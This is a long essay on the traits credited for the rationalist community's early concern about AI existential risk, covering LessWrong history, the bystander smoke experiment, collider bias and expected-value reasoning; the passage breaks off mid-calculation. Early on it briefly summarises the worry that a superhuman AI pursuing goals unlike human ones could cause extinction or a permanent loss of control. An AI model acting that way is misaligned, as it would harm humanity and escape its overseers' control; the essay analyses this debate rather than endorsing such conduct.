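# The traits credited for the rationalist community's early concern about AI risk

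## The community, its early worry about AI and the five traits

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to improve their own reasoning and gather mainly around the website LessWrong. Its most influential writer is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher. About twenty years before the worry became common, Yudkowsky and others in the network argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Admirers and critics often attribute this early concern to five traits of the members: taking ideas seriously, indifference to social embarrassment, explicit expected-value reasoning, familiarity with science fiction, and neurodivergence, which is the most contested. A simpler alternative is that a few founders may have had the worry first, for whatever reason, and passed it on to everyone else.

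### From mailing lists to LessWrong

In the late 1990s, people interested in nanotechnology, cryonics and other futuristic technologies talked on an email list called "extropians". One of them was Yudkowsky, who had written the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. He later split off his own list, SL4, for ideas he thought most people found too shocking to discuss coherently ("SL" stands for "shock level"). The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first SL4 email to 6 February 2000. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in July of that year.

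In *My recollection of how this all got started*, one early subscriber remembers a long argument on SL4 about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities) would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky said it would be dangerous. The subscriber "was eventually convinced", and adds that some people from those days remain unconvinced.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006. Yudkowsky's essays from 2006 to 2009, on reasoning and on AI, are now known as the Sequences, and they became the initial material for LessWrong. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the site's launch to February 2009, while the EA Forum, the discussion site of the neighbouring effective altruism movement, dates it to early March. Some of the first users came from SL4. Around 2013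 many of the core writers gradually left for other projects or their own blogs, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten), became a second centre of the community.

### The worry, and what "early" means

The worry is that somebody will build an AI much more capable than any human, that the AI will pursue a goal that differs from what people want, and that people will lose. The AI need not be malicious. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Book Review*, compares the outcome to what humans did to woolly mammoths and moas, which died out as a by-product of humans pursuing other things. MIRI's current position is blunter than most. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write in *The Problem* that they expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. In milder versions of the worry, humanity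 survives but permanently loses control of its future. Both outcomes count as AI existential risk, a term that excludes harms such as unemployment and deepfakes.

Worry about AI risk is ordinary in late 2026. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* summarises a large 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of extinction or something about as bad. The worry spread to the public fairly recently, but before this autumn's headlines. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were already concerned in 2023.

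"Early" here means roughly the 2000s and the first years of the 2010s, and doesn't imply that the worry was correct. The psychologist Steven Pinker still disputes the whole case, and Alexander was still answering him this October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. A trait could explain why people reached a belief before others did, whether or not the belief is true. The journalist Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that Yudkowsky "defected from the optimists' camp", so the founding dates above don't settle when the worry began.

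### Five traits and what people credit them with

*Taking ideas seriously* is the community's own name for one of its virtues. LessWrong's *Taking Ideas Seriously* describes it as a habit of noticing when a new idea should have large consequences for the rest of what one thinks. Its opposite is compartmentalising, as when a scientist thinks carefully about evidence at work but never applies the same standards to religion or politics. Ozy Brennan, writing as a member in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, adds that one must also act on what a belief implies. On this account, other people heard that machines might one day outthink humans and found the idea interesting but carried on as before, while rationalists asked what followed from it and rearranged their lives. Brennan credits the community with being among the first to warn about AI, but also traces the violence of the Zizians,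 a splinter group linked to six deaths, to an obscure theory of decision-making that its members took entirely seriously. By itself, then, the trait doesn't explain why rationalists worried about AI in particular, because it amplifies the effect of any argument a person has accepted.

*Indifference to social embarrassment* has a more definite mechanism behind it, which Yudkowsky describes in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that the same fear kept people quiet about AI. On this view, those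 who don't mind looking foolish will speak first. Grace (2021), a researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky about how fire alarms work and whether anyone is waiting for one, still gives such people a central role. She thinks concern normally spreads through accumulating evidence, escalating discussion and "brave people calling the problem early and eating the potential embarrassment". The experiment varied the students' company rather than their personalities, so it supports the idea that social pressure silences people but doesn't show that some people are immune to it.

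*Explicit expected-value reasoning* means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of a decision by its probability, then adding up the results. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive. The expected loss is then 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives, so even an expensive precaution can seem worthwhile. The causal claim is that this arithmetic let people act on a risk they thought unlikely, while others waited until they were convinced. Such reasoning usually accompanies consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong by their results. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought consequentialism one of the riskier ideas to take seriously, because a large enough benefit can seem to justify almost any harm. The habit of putting numbers on outcomes also shows in the term "p(doom)", which people in and around the tech world now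 use to compare their personal probabilities that AI will end the human species.

Of the five traits, *familiarity with science fiction* has the shortest causal explanation. People who grew up on novels about thinking machines found the idea easier to picture, and so considered it sooner. *Rationalism before the Sequences* names science fiction as one of four backgrounds to Yudkowsky's writing, along with analytic philosophy, Zen Buddhism and General Semantics (a twentieth-century programme for thinking more clearly about words). Critics draw the same connection with the opposite intent. *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* argues that techno-optimism, with AI doom as its offshoot, has its main intellectual foundation in postwar science fiction, mostly through films, television and comics. The two sides more or less agree that science fiction had an influence, but disagree about whether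 it prepared people for a real danger or convinced them of an imaginary one.

*Neurodivergence* is an umbrella term for autism, ADHD and similar conditions. The claims about it here mostly concern autism, and they are less precise than those about the other traits. Brennan assumes that many rationalists are neurodivergent but does not use this to explain their warnings about AI. Among critics, *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* attributes the ideas to "a unique group of people with peculiar ways of thinking", which hints at something similar without naming a condition. A testable version of the claim would be that autistic people are less swayed by what others think, more inclined to follow an argument to an odd conclusion, or more likely to spend years on one subject. In each version autism acts through another trait, and the first two are close to traits already on the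 list. So if the claim is right, neurodivergence may explain the other traits rather than be a separate one.

### Noticing, believing, saying and acting

"Being early about AI risk" covers at least four steps, and people drop out at each one. A person has to come across the argument, accept it, say so publicly, and act on it.

Aaronson, for example, stopped after the first. He had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006, and for years he saw runaway AI as a distraction from climate change. He had the same access to the argument as many members and shared their liking for odd ideas. He later changed his mind partly because machine learning had progressed and he found some research papers interesting, but also because of Alexander's writing and the way rationalists stood by him during an online row. On SL4, plenty of people got no further than belief. The early subscriber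 recalls that many of them were convinced AGI would be dangerous but were "all too stupid to help".

The traits bear on different points along this path. Science fiction should matter most for noticing, and nobody needs it to act. Expected-value reasoning lets a person act on a mere possibility, which makes full belief less necessary. Taking ideas seriously covers the step from belief to action. Embarrassment most obviously affects speaking up, but Grace points out that Darley and Latané themselves leaned towards a different explanation of the smoke experiment, in which people see others looking relaxed and fail to recognise the danger. If they were right, the students in company were less alarmed, not just hiding their alarm. Independence of judgement, rather than a thick skin, would then protect a person, and it would affect belief, well before anyone had to speak up.

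A survey about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can provide some evidence about what members believe, but very little about who would have said in public in 2003 that one was likely.

### Four tests of a trait

One way to test whether a trait explains the early worry is to check whether it is more common in the community than in a suitable comparison population. The main difficulty is choosing that population. Aaronson notes that rationalists skew male and reasonably well off, and that many have technical backgrounds. Any trait that is common among male programmers will therefore look common among rationalists when they are compared with the general public, even if the trait has nothing to do with AI. A fairer comparison is with other people of the same age, sex and occupation.

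Another test is the within-group correlation between the trait and the worry. If a trait produces the worry, members who have it should, other things being equal, worry more than members who lack it. The test is easy to run because a single survey can include both questions. It also rules out some traits that are over-represented in the community but don't produce the worry. For example, a community could be full of science-fiction readers simply because it is full of programmers, and its few non-readers might worry just as much.

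Comparing the community with other groups can help show whether a trait was enough to produce the worry, or necessary for it. Science-fiction fandom is much larger and older than LessWrong. If its members did not take up the worry, then reading science fiction was not enough. A group that came to the worry early without a given trait would show that the trait was not necessary. Neither finding would rule out a trait as a cause, because it may matter only in combination with another. For example, science fiction might have no effect alone but a considerable effect on someone who also takes ideas seriously.

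A trait must come before the worry to have caused it, and this is the test people most often skip. The order is usually easy to accept for autism and childhood reading. It is harder to establish for taking ideas seriously and expected-value reasoning, because the community teaches both. A newcomer in 2010 might have read the Sequences, learned to multiply probabilities by stakes, and learned in the same months that AI might kill everyone. A survey two years later would find both the reasoning style and the worry in that person, even if neither had caused the other.

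### The founder effect

That newcomer also illustrates the main alternative to all five traits as an explanation, which is a founder effect. In genetics, this happens when a few settlers start an isolated population and their descendants carry whatever gene variants the settlers happened to have, useful or not. A belief can spread through a group in a similar way. The founders hold it, recruit people who find it appealing, and teach it to the rest. After ten years, it looks as if the belief came from the members' own traits.

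The community's history fits this pattern unusually well. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how people on SL4 reasoned and went to work on AI safety directly. When he made less progress than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the work required. He wanted to create a culture that would let him return to research while he continued to find and train new researchers. Concern about AI was therefore a reason for building the community as well as a result of it. Distrusting mainstream experts does not protect people from this kind of influence. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher whom Brennan interviewed, says of rationalists, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

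Some evidence counts against a strong version of this story. Some people on SL4 remained unconvinced even after years of Yudkowsky's arguments. Brennan describes him as distant from community-building and says he surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, which someone trying to manufacture a consensus would not do.

The founder effect does not explain why the founders themselves worried. A trait might well be the answer, but there were too few founders for a survey to find a correlation, so dated documents are the only real evidence about them. Statistics can help with the followers, because the two explanations predict different patterns. If members got the worry from the founders, it should rise with exposure, measured by years on the site or how much of the Sequences a person has read. If a trait is responsible, people with the same exposure should differ in how much they worry,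 depending on the trait. A mixture is also possible, with the founders supplying the argument and the trait determining who stayed to listen.

### What goes wrong when one studies only members

Nearly all the survey evidence comes from people who had already joined the community, and people don't join at random. The following numbers are invented to show how much this can distort the evidence.

Imagine a pool of 11,000 people who might have come across LessWrong. Of these, 1,000 have some trait and 10,000 do not. In this pool, people with the trait are more likely to worry about AI: 40 percent of them do, compared with 20 percent of the rest. Now suppose some people join because they are worried about AI, and others because the community suits people with the trait. Half of everyone who has the trait, the worry or both joins. Of the 8,000 people with neither, one in eight joins.

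| Invented figures | People in the pool | Worried, in the pool | Members | Worried, among members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the trait | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |
| Without the trait | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 2,000 | 1,000 (50%) |

A researcher who surveyed only the members would find that 40 percent of people with the trait worry, against 50 percent of those without it, and might conclude that the trait protects against the worry. In the whole pool, people with the trait are twice as likely to worry. If 1,500 of the people with neither the trait nor the worry had joined, instead of 1,000, both figures among members would have been 40 percent and the researcher would have found no difference. The trait would still easily pass the over-representation test, since 20 percent of members have it, compared with about 9 percent of the pool.

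The reversal comes from the two routes in. A member without the trait has probably come for some other reason, and worry about AI is a common one. A member with the trait may have come for the company. Statisticians call this collider bias, and one can write down its size. Take the odds of worrying (the number who worry divided by the number who don't) for people with the trait, and divide by the same odds for people without it. The result is the odds ratio, and a figure above 1 means the trait goes with the worry. Then

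odds ratio among members = odds ratio in the pool × (a × d) / (b × c)

where a is the share who join among people with both the trait and the worry, b among those with only the trait, c among those with only the worry, and d among those with neither. In the example the pool's odds ratio is about 2.67 and the correction is (0.5 × 0.125) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.25, which gives 0.67 among members.

The correction can also push the other way. If hardly anyone joins without both the trait and the worry, a is large compared with b, c and d, the factor can rise well above 1, and a survey of members may show a strong correlation where the pool has none. If the trait and the worry each multiply a person's chance of joining independently, the factor is exactly 1 and the survey's odds ratio is correct. Readers of a members' survey cannot tell which of these cases applies, because the data leave out the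 people who never joined. The LessWrong census, the community's own survey, is also voluntary, so the same problem arises again with which members choose to answer.

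## Insiders' accounts: acting on strange arguments and ignoring ridicule

When members of the community explain why they worried about AI before other people did, they most often cite a willingness to act on strange arguments and an indifference to ridicule. They describe both traits in essays for other members, and some of the sharpest objections also come from within the community.

### How a belief is supposed to spread

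In his 2010 LessWrong essay *Taking Ideas Seriously*, Will Newsome pictures a person's beliefs as a web in which each belief makes others more or less likely. Taking an idea seriously means changing one belief and then updating every belief connected to it. Most people change only the one belief. Newsome's best example of a full update is losing one's religion, which forces a person to rethink many other things.

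The process applies to AI roughly as follows. A person accepts that no God watches over the universe, so nothing guarantees that events turn out well for people. Newsome complains that some AI researchers fully understand this but still fail to notice that it makes a powerful AI dangerous. Someone who does notice sees that everyone they love is at stake, and responds as they would to any other threat to those people. Before a friend has an operation, Newsome reads the medical research to check that the operation works, and when he learns that an AI might destroy everything he cares about, he reads the research on that too.

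Some invented numbers show what consistency demands. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that machines will outthink people this century. If they do, there is a 40 percent chance that they will pursue goals people don't share, and if that happens too, a 50 percent chance of disaster. Then

P(disaster) ≥ 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1

The result is a minimum because disaster could also happen in other ways. A person who compartmentalises can hold all three opinions and still answer "one in a thousand" when asked about the end of the world. A person who takes ideas seriously sees that these answers conflict and has to revise one of them, either by changing the last answer or by deciding that the initial 50 percent was too high. Newsome's definition allows for both, because he asks people to consider what follows if the idea is wrong as well as if it is right, but nearly all his examples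 lead to the drastic conclusion.

Anna Salamon (2010), in *Compartmentalization in epistemic and instrumental rationality*, gives two reasons why people can fail to update their other beliefs when they learn something new. (Salamon later helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning.) First, people hold too many beliefs to recheck them all each time, so they miss some by accident. For example, people who know that ghosts don't exist still get nervous in a haunted house. Second, people learn to think in ways that bring them status, approval or a feeling of competence, and they avoid information that threatens these. Someone who wants both to tell the truth and to be liked may convince themselves that their friends' politics are correct.

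If Salamon is right about reward, the two traits that insiders name are partly one trait, because fear of disapproval would stop people from reaching a conclusion as well as from voicing it. To address both problems, she suggests finding a goal outside oneself to care about and thinking through in advance how one would cope if a painful belief turned out to be true. She also suggests stating facts bluntly, because more of the mind understands "Aunt Jane is dead" than "Aunt Jane passed away".

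Both writers treat the habit as something people can learn. Newsome says he doesn't have it naturally, but he is reasonably sure that anyone with a decent grasp of the Sequences can pick it up. This makes it harder to use the trait to explain the worry, because his readers may have learned both from the same essays, as the 2010 newcomer did.

Newsome describes the habit as coming first only in Yudkowsky's case. The idea was the Singularity, a point at which smarter-than-human intelligence abruptly transforms the world. Newsome thinks that almost anybody else would have found it neat and gone off to study string theory, whereas Yudkowsky saw at once that it affected everything else he believed. This may be accurate, but if Yudkowsky began as an optimist, as the journalist Singal says, taking the idea seriously made him enthusiastic before it made him afraid. The habit would explain why the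 Singularity mattered so much to him, but not why he came to think it would go badly.

### Taking the wrong idea seriously

Newsome listed ideas he thought LessWrong and society should take much more seriously, including existential risk, the Singularity, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and world economic collapse. He also scolded himself for being slow to take electromagnetic-pulse attacks and the cosmologist Max Tegmark's theory of multiple universes seriously. Sixteen years later, AI risk is an ordinary worry, but the world economy has not collapsed and nobody has built the nanotechnology that futurists of the time had in mind. The habit gave all these ideas a similar urgency, so it can't have helped him tell which would matter, though one good call among a few long shots may be a respectable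 record. Newsome eventually disowned the essay, which now opens with a line saying so.

A reader called rwallace objected at the time that minds, like warships, have compartments so that one hole can't sink them. His example was a biochemist who wrote a painstaking book against evolution, full of arguments that rwallace thought he could demolish in five minutes from an armchair. In rwallace's view, the biochemist would have avoided this gross professional error if he had kept his faith separate from his work, as religious scientists usually do. Rwallace considered the Singularity another mistaken idea, harmless only as long as people kept it in its compartment. Another reader answered that compartments are a bad design if small holes are common and the crew never fixes them.

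Salamon accepted a good deal of this. She wrote that someone who believes in hell but seldom thinks about it will live fairly normally, whereas someone who works out the consequences may live in constant fear. She thought most LessWrong readers could avoid the danger by never letting a new theory overwrite what they already knew from experience, and by asking what most people would do and doing that if it looked like the better bet. The advice is sensible, but in 2010 most people were doing nothing about AI, so a reader who relied on it heavily would have avoided bad ideas but also overlooked AI risk.

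The most general version of the warning is older than either essay. Phil Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, observes that religious converts are often more zealous than people who grew up in the faith, because converts haven't learned which commandments everyone ignores and so try to obey them all. Goetz thinks every culture carries dangerous ideas together with blind spots that stop people from acting on them, and that a little reasoning can remove the blind spots but leave the dangerous ideas. The later post *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* restates this in logical terms. If reasoning convinces a person that P implies Q, and they already believe P, they are now committed to Q, even though they may have absorbed P without examining it.

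One of Goetz's own examples does not fit his description of a disorder. He says Americans long professed that all people are equal, but had blind spots so large that the belief did not even move them to free slaves. Anyone who lost those blind spots and followed the belief to its conclusion would have become an abolitionist. His evidence for the harmful cases is also thin, mostly missionaries' stories and a count of 75 Muslim terrorists, more than half of whom had attended a Western college. He compares the terrorists with Muslims in general, who seldom have. A fairer comparison would be with other Muslims of similar wealth and education.

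In the comments below Goetz's essay, one reader made an early attempt to apply the idea to the Singularity Institute. The commenter wrote that most people say every human life counts equally and enjoy films in which a small band saves the world, but that the institute's founders took both notions seriously and acted on them, and almost everyone else thought they were weird. A second commenter disagreed, saying that plenty of young people want to save the world and that outsiders found the institute weird because its plan looked like science fiction. If the second commenter was right, the founders were unusual in the premise they accepted, and their readiness to act on it was fairly ordinary. Another reader offered a simpler explanation for why converts are zealous, which is that converting takes zeal and so selects for zealous people. The same selection may well apply to people who join a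 small movement to prevent the end of the world.

### When to ignore a good argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (January 2013), Scott Alexander argues that taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 percent of people, 99 percent of the time. As a young man he read the pseudo-historian Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around the idea that Venus had once been a comet, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, as did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories all contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in ancient history, and he now sides with the professors however good an opposing argument sounds.

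Behind this is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is the fact that an argument sounds convincing:

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(sounds convincing, if true) / P(sounds convincing, if false)

If false claims come with arguments just as convincing as those for true ones, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The table shows the calculation with invented figures for a strange claim that starts with a 1 percent chance of being true. In this example, a true claim would come with a convincing argument 90 percent of the time.

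| How often the reader finds a false claim convincing | Fraction | Chance the claim is true, after a convincing argument |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1% |
| 45% | 2 | 2% |
| 9% | 10 | 9% |
| 0.9% | 100 | 50% |

A reader in the top row should ignore clever arguments, while one in the bottom row should take them very seriously. The value of the habit therefore depends almost entirely on a separate skill, telling good arguments from bad ones. LessWrong's own definition of the trait includes a warning that people who lack this skill become vulnerable to convincing but wrong arguments. It is hard to know which row anyone belonged in for AI in the early 2000s, because nobody had practised on a long series of arguments about superhuman machines and found out afterwards which were sound.

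Alexander also notices that the people he knows who are best at taking ideas seriously are the smartest and most rational ones. This may be because it takes intelligence to overcome a natural reluctance. He offers another explanation, that less able people who try it get talked into something terrible and learn to stop, so only the clever ones still do it. In that case the habit and good judgement would go together on LessWrong even though the habit had not produced the judgement. He adds that even these people don't take every argument seriously. He has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that everyone is living in a computer simulation, but he has also never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

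Despite the 99 percent figure, he sees value in the trait. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, he says, but they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong, and keep at it until normal people start to consider the possibility. This plausibly describes what the rationalists did about AI. It also implies that a group of such people would raise a number of false alarms, and that nobody could tell whether an alarm was real just from the group's willingness to trust arguments.

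Other people use a filter that is easier to apply. In *Crazy New Ideas*, the investor Paul Graham (2021) agrees that most implausible-sounding ideas are bad and can safely be dismissed. He makes an exception when the person proposing the idea is reasonable and an expert in the field, since such a person knows how odd it sounds and proposes it anyway. By this rule, few people would have listened to Yudkowsky in 2000, when he was self-taught and had no standing among AI researchers. By 2017 he could cite the support of Stuart Russell, one of the best-known AI researchers. Graham's rule would eventually have led a careful outsider to AI risk, perhaps fifteen years after SL4. Taking ideas seriously added a willingness to listen before anyone with credentials had vouched for the idea, but people who do this will also listen to a lot of cranks.

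Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community, wrote a 2025 article in *Asterisk* about rationalist groups that went wrong. One of them, the violent Zizians, came out of the same culture as MIRI's supporters and also prized acting on strange arguments. The difference between the two groups must therefore lie in the ideas they started from or in what they had around them to check their conclusions.

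Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has also noticed that the community worries most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. If ten possible catastrophes each look about 10 percent likely at first, and researchers can properly study only five of them, most of those five will turn out to be manageable and drop off the list. The other five will stay at 10 percent because nobody can learn enough to rule them out, so they will end up at the top even though they seemed no more dangerous than the rest at first. Climate researchers can use tested models and a long record of past temperatures, while people thinking about misaligned AI have had to rely on loose analogies and abstract arguments. Garfinkel doesn't conclude that the worry is irrational, because a 10 percent chance of catastrophe deserves attention whether or not anyone can analyse it. But the pattern would explain why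 AI stayed on the community's list for so long without assuming any special trait in its members beyond a willingness to put AI on the list at all.

### The smoke-filled room

The case for embarrassment depends unusually heavily on the smoke experiment. Latane and Darley (1968) reported three versions of it in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students sat alone, with actors, or in groups of three students who were not in on the plan.

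| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% of the students |
| One student and two indifferent actors | 10% of the students |
| Three ordinary students | At least one student in 3 of the 8 groups |

In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, although it got thick enough to make them cough. If each student had behaved as they would have alone, the chance that all three would sit still was 0.25³, or under 2 percent, so somebody should have reported it in about 98 percent of the groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

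This is usually called pluralistic ignorance. Each student takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, when the others are only keeping their faces blank while they work out what is happening. A psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, emphasizes this problem of interpretation because emergencies are rare and usually ambiguous when they start.

In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky emphasizes shame. He points out that smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since alarms are nearly always false, yet people walk out calmly for an alarm and hesitate over smoke. He attributes this to common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks silly for leaving. He thinks people who hesitate over smoke are unsure what others will think of them, though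 they believe they are unsure about the fire.

He had been less certain of this in an earlier essay on the same research, *Bystander Apathy*, where he wrote only that nervousness about acting in public "may also play a role". He did argue there against one rival explanation, that people in groups leave the responsibility to somebody else. The students in the smoke were in danger themselves, so they had good reason to act on their own behalf. That is a good argument against the rival explanation, but it doesn't help to decide between shame and honest misreading, because a student who has misread the smoke sees no danger to escape.

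The claim about traits depends mostly on whether some people resist the effect. A quarter of the students who were alone did nothing and a tenth of those with the actors did something, so individuals clearly varied. The two psychologists looked into this in a companion experiment, in which people heard what sounded like a stranger having a seizure. According to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, measures of personality and background had little influence on who helped. The experiment isn't a direct test, because it measured helping a stranger rather than saying something unpopular, but it doesn't support the idea that a certain type of person is unaffected by social pressure. Later experiments on conformity in autistic people bear on that idea more directly.

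### From a room of students to a field of experts

Yudkowsky then compared AI researchers to the students and progress in AI to the smoke. He argued that nothing short of a working AGI would make it safe to look worried, so people waiting for such an event would wait until it was too late. He offered a test for readers who think there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within some number of years but feel that this is too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everybody on Earth agreed on the figure and on what to do about it. If acting then feels easier, the probability wasn't the reason they hesitated.

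Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from the experts themselves. At one conference he listened to a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything and a high score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence came from wanting to sound sober rather than from a model of future progress.

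He found the same thing in a 2017 survey of 352 researchers. When the question was about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast was an even chance within 44 years. When it was about machines doing every occupation, the forecast was 121 years, although this can't come later, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

The answers show that the experts had no settled view about when AGI would arrive, but not that embarrassment was the reason. People give inconsistent answers to strange questions about the distant future even when nobody is watching, and a survey form is about as private as the room with one student in it. Yudkowsky's historical examples have a similar weakness. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he achieved it. But he was talking to his own brother, so he presumably had little fear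 of looking foolish and seems to have been discouraged and wrong.

The experiment also differed from the situation in AI in ways that matter to the argument. The actors' calm was fake and, by design, carried no information, so a student who relied on it was making a mistake. AI researchers who seemed relaxed in 2005 knew a lot about what their programs could and couldn't do, and it was reasonable for an outsider to take their calm as evidence. The two sides disagreed about whether it was good evidence, and no experiment on students can settle that. The students also had only minutes to decide, and reporting the smoke would have taken very little effort, whereas a researcher deciding whether to change fields had years to think and talk it over, and a career to lose. There was also no fire. According to Grace, students who stayed put tended to say afterwards that it probably wasn't smoke, and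 they were right.

Grace grants that shame makes people less cautious but doubts that an alarm removes the shame. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm rings as well, and the person sitting among actors still doesn't leave. From this and other cases, she argues that people leave buildings for a mixture of reasons: the noise is unbearable, somebody in authority tells them to go, or the alarm woke them. Concern about the ozone layer and concern about recombinant DNA (splicing genes from one organism into another) each began with a small group and spread as evidence and argument built up, without any single moment that made worry respectable.

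Something like this has now happened with AI, and worrying about it has become ordinary, although no single event convinced everyone. Yudkowsky did allow for a general panic, but he expected it to happen by coincidence and for terrible reasons. Even so, the prediction that people would do nothing until an alarm rang looks too strong.

Some people did name an alarm in advance. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, a sceptic about the risk, proposed "canaries", developments that would mean it was time to worry. In the EA Forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni*, one commenter replied that this works only if the canaries arrive well before AGI. That reply is about how much warning people would need, not about embarrassment, which suggests that at least some of those who waited had a reason for waiting.

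A weaker version of the embarrassment story is still plausible. In 2021 Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher surveyed gave about a 5 percent chance of AI destroying the world or doing something equally bad. Very few researchers said so in public at the time. They admitted to a concern when answering a questionnaire alone that they seldom raised among colleagues, which is roughly what one would expect from the smoke experiment. But such surveys date from well after the rationalists began, so they cannot show what researchers privately thought in 2003.

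Even the weaker version doesn't require rationalists to have been unusually brave. In 2000, Yudkowsky had no university colleagues who might ridicule him, and the people whose opinion he cared about were presumably on SL4, where shocking ideas were welcome. A computer scientist with the same temperament who was seeking tenure would have had more to lose. The experiment also lends some support to the founder effect. Students stayed calm when the people around them were calm, and by the same reasoning a newcomer who spent every evening with people alarmed about AI would probably become alarmed, however easily embarrassed they were.

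Fear of embarrassment can keep people from worrying about false dangers as well as real ones. Grace asks her readers to consider whether embarrassment is part of why they are relaxed about soil loss, spiders, chemicals in paint, and the theory that Democratic elites drink the blood of children. Someone with no fear of ridicule would be free to worry about all four. Indifference to embarrassment, like taking ideas seriously, can therefore explain why a person was early to an unpopular belief, but it doesn't help in judging whether the belief was true. The community's quick reaction to the 2020 pandemic is a case where one can at least check the outcome.

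### How far to trust the insiders

Nearly all of these accounts date from long after the events they explain. Newsome wrote ten years after the Singularity Institute was founded, and his story of Yudkowsky's first encounter with the Singularity is an admirer's second-hand account of an event more than a decade earlier. People who look back on a decision tend to remember reasons that fit how it turned out. If concern about AI had faded by 2010, people might have remembered the same teenage conversion as a youthful obsession.

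The insiders who wrote these accounts are self-selected, like the members who answer a survey. People who took the idea of a Singularity seriously in 1999, thought hard about it and decided it was nothing to worry about had little reason to write essays on LessWrong about their intellectual habits. People who were shy and easily embarrassed but worried anyway had little reason to write them either.

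Some of the writers had something to gain. Yudkowsky's essay is both an analysis and an appeal to act, and in it he recalls the years when his institute was short of money and donors who said "next year" said it again a year later. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted the essay to the organisation's followers and quoted its closing lines, on the choice between acting despite the uncertainty and not acting until it is too late. This does not make the argument wrong, but the newsletter's readers were potential supporters, and Yudkowsky was telling them that a fear of looking silly stood between them and the right decision.

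Testimony against the witness's own interest normally deserves more weight, and there is a fair amount of it here. Goetz and Alexander both warned their readers about a habit those readers were proud of, and Newsome took back his essay. The warnings are good evidence that members valued the habit and that it could do harm. They are weaker evidence that members had more of it than other people, because the critics seldom question that part, and it is still a compliment to be told that you reason too consistently for your own good. Cryonics sign-ups offer a rough check, since people who say they take the idea seriously have either paid for it or not.

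Salamon came closest to naming the problem, in an essay on another subject. She listed ways people can reward themselves without achieving any of their goals. These included surrounding themselves with people who agree with them and convincing themselves that they had "understood important matters others had missed".

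## Expected-value arguments for working on AI risk

In 2009 Anna Salamon gave the closing talk at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference, and tried to calculate how much good people could do by working on AI risk. Calculations of this kind compare different uses of the same money:

value per dollar = (what is at stake × reduction in the probability of losing it) / cost

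A given sum of money tends to reduce a risk more if the risk is neglected. The first researcher on a problem may find the obvious safeguards, while the ten-thousandth adds very little. Spending on a risk that most experts ignore can therefore do more good than spending on a more probable one that already has thousands of people working on it.

### Salamon's estimate

A LessWrong reader who had watched the talk listed its four inputs in *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*. Salamon gave an 80 percent chance that humanity eventually builds AI, an 80 percent chance that AI without safeguards kills everyone, a 40 percent chance that people manage to create safeguards, and a 30 percent chance that the work then under way is what saves them. Multiplying these gives

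0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0768

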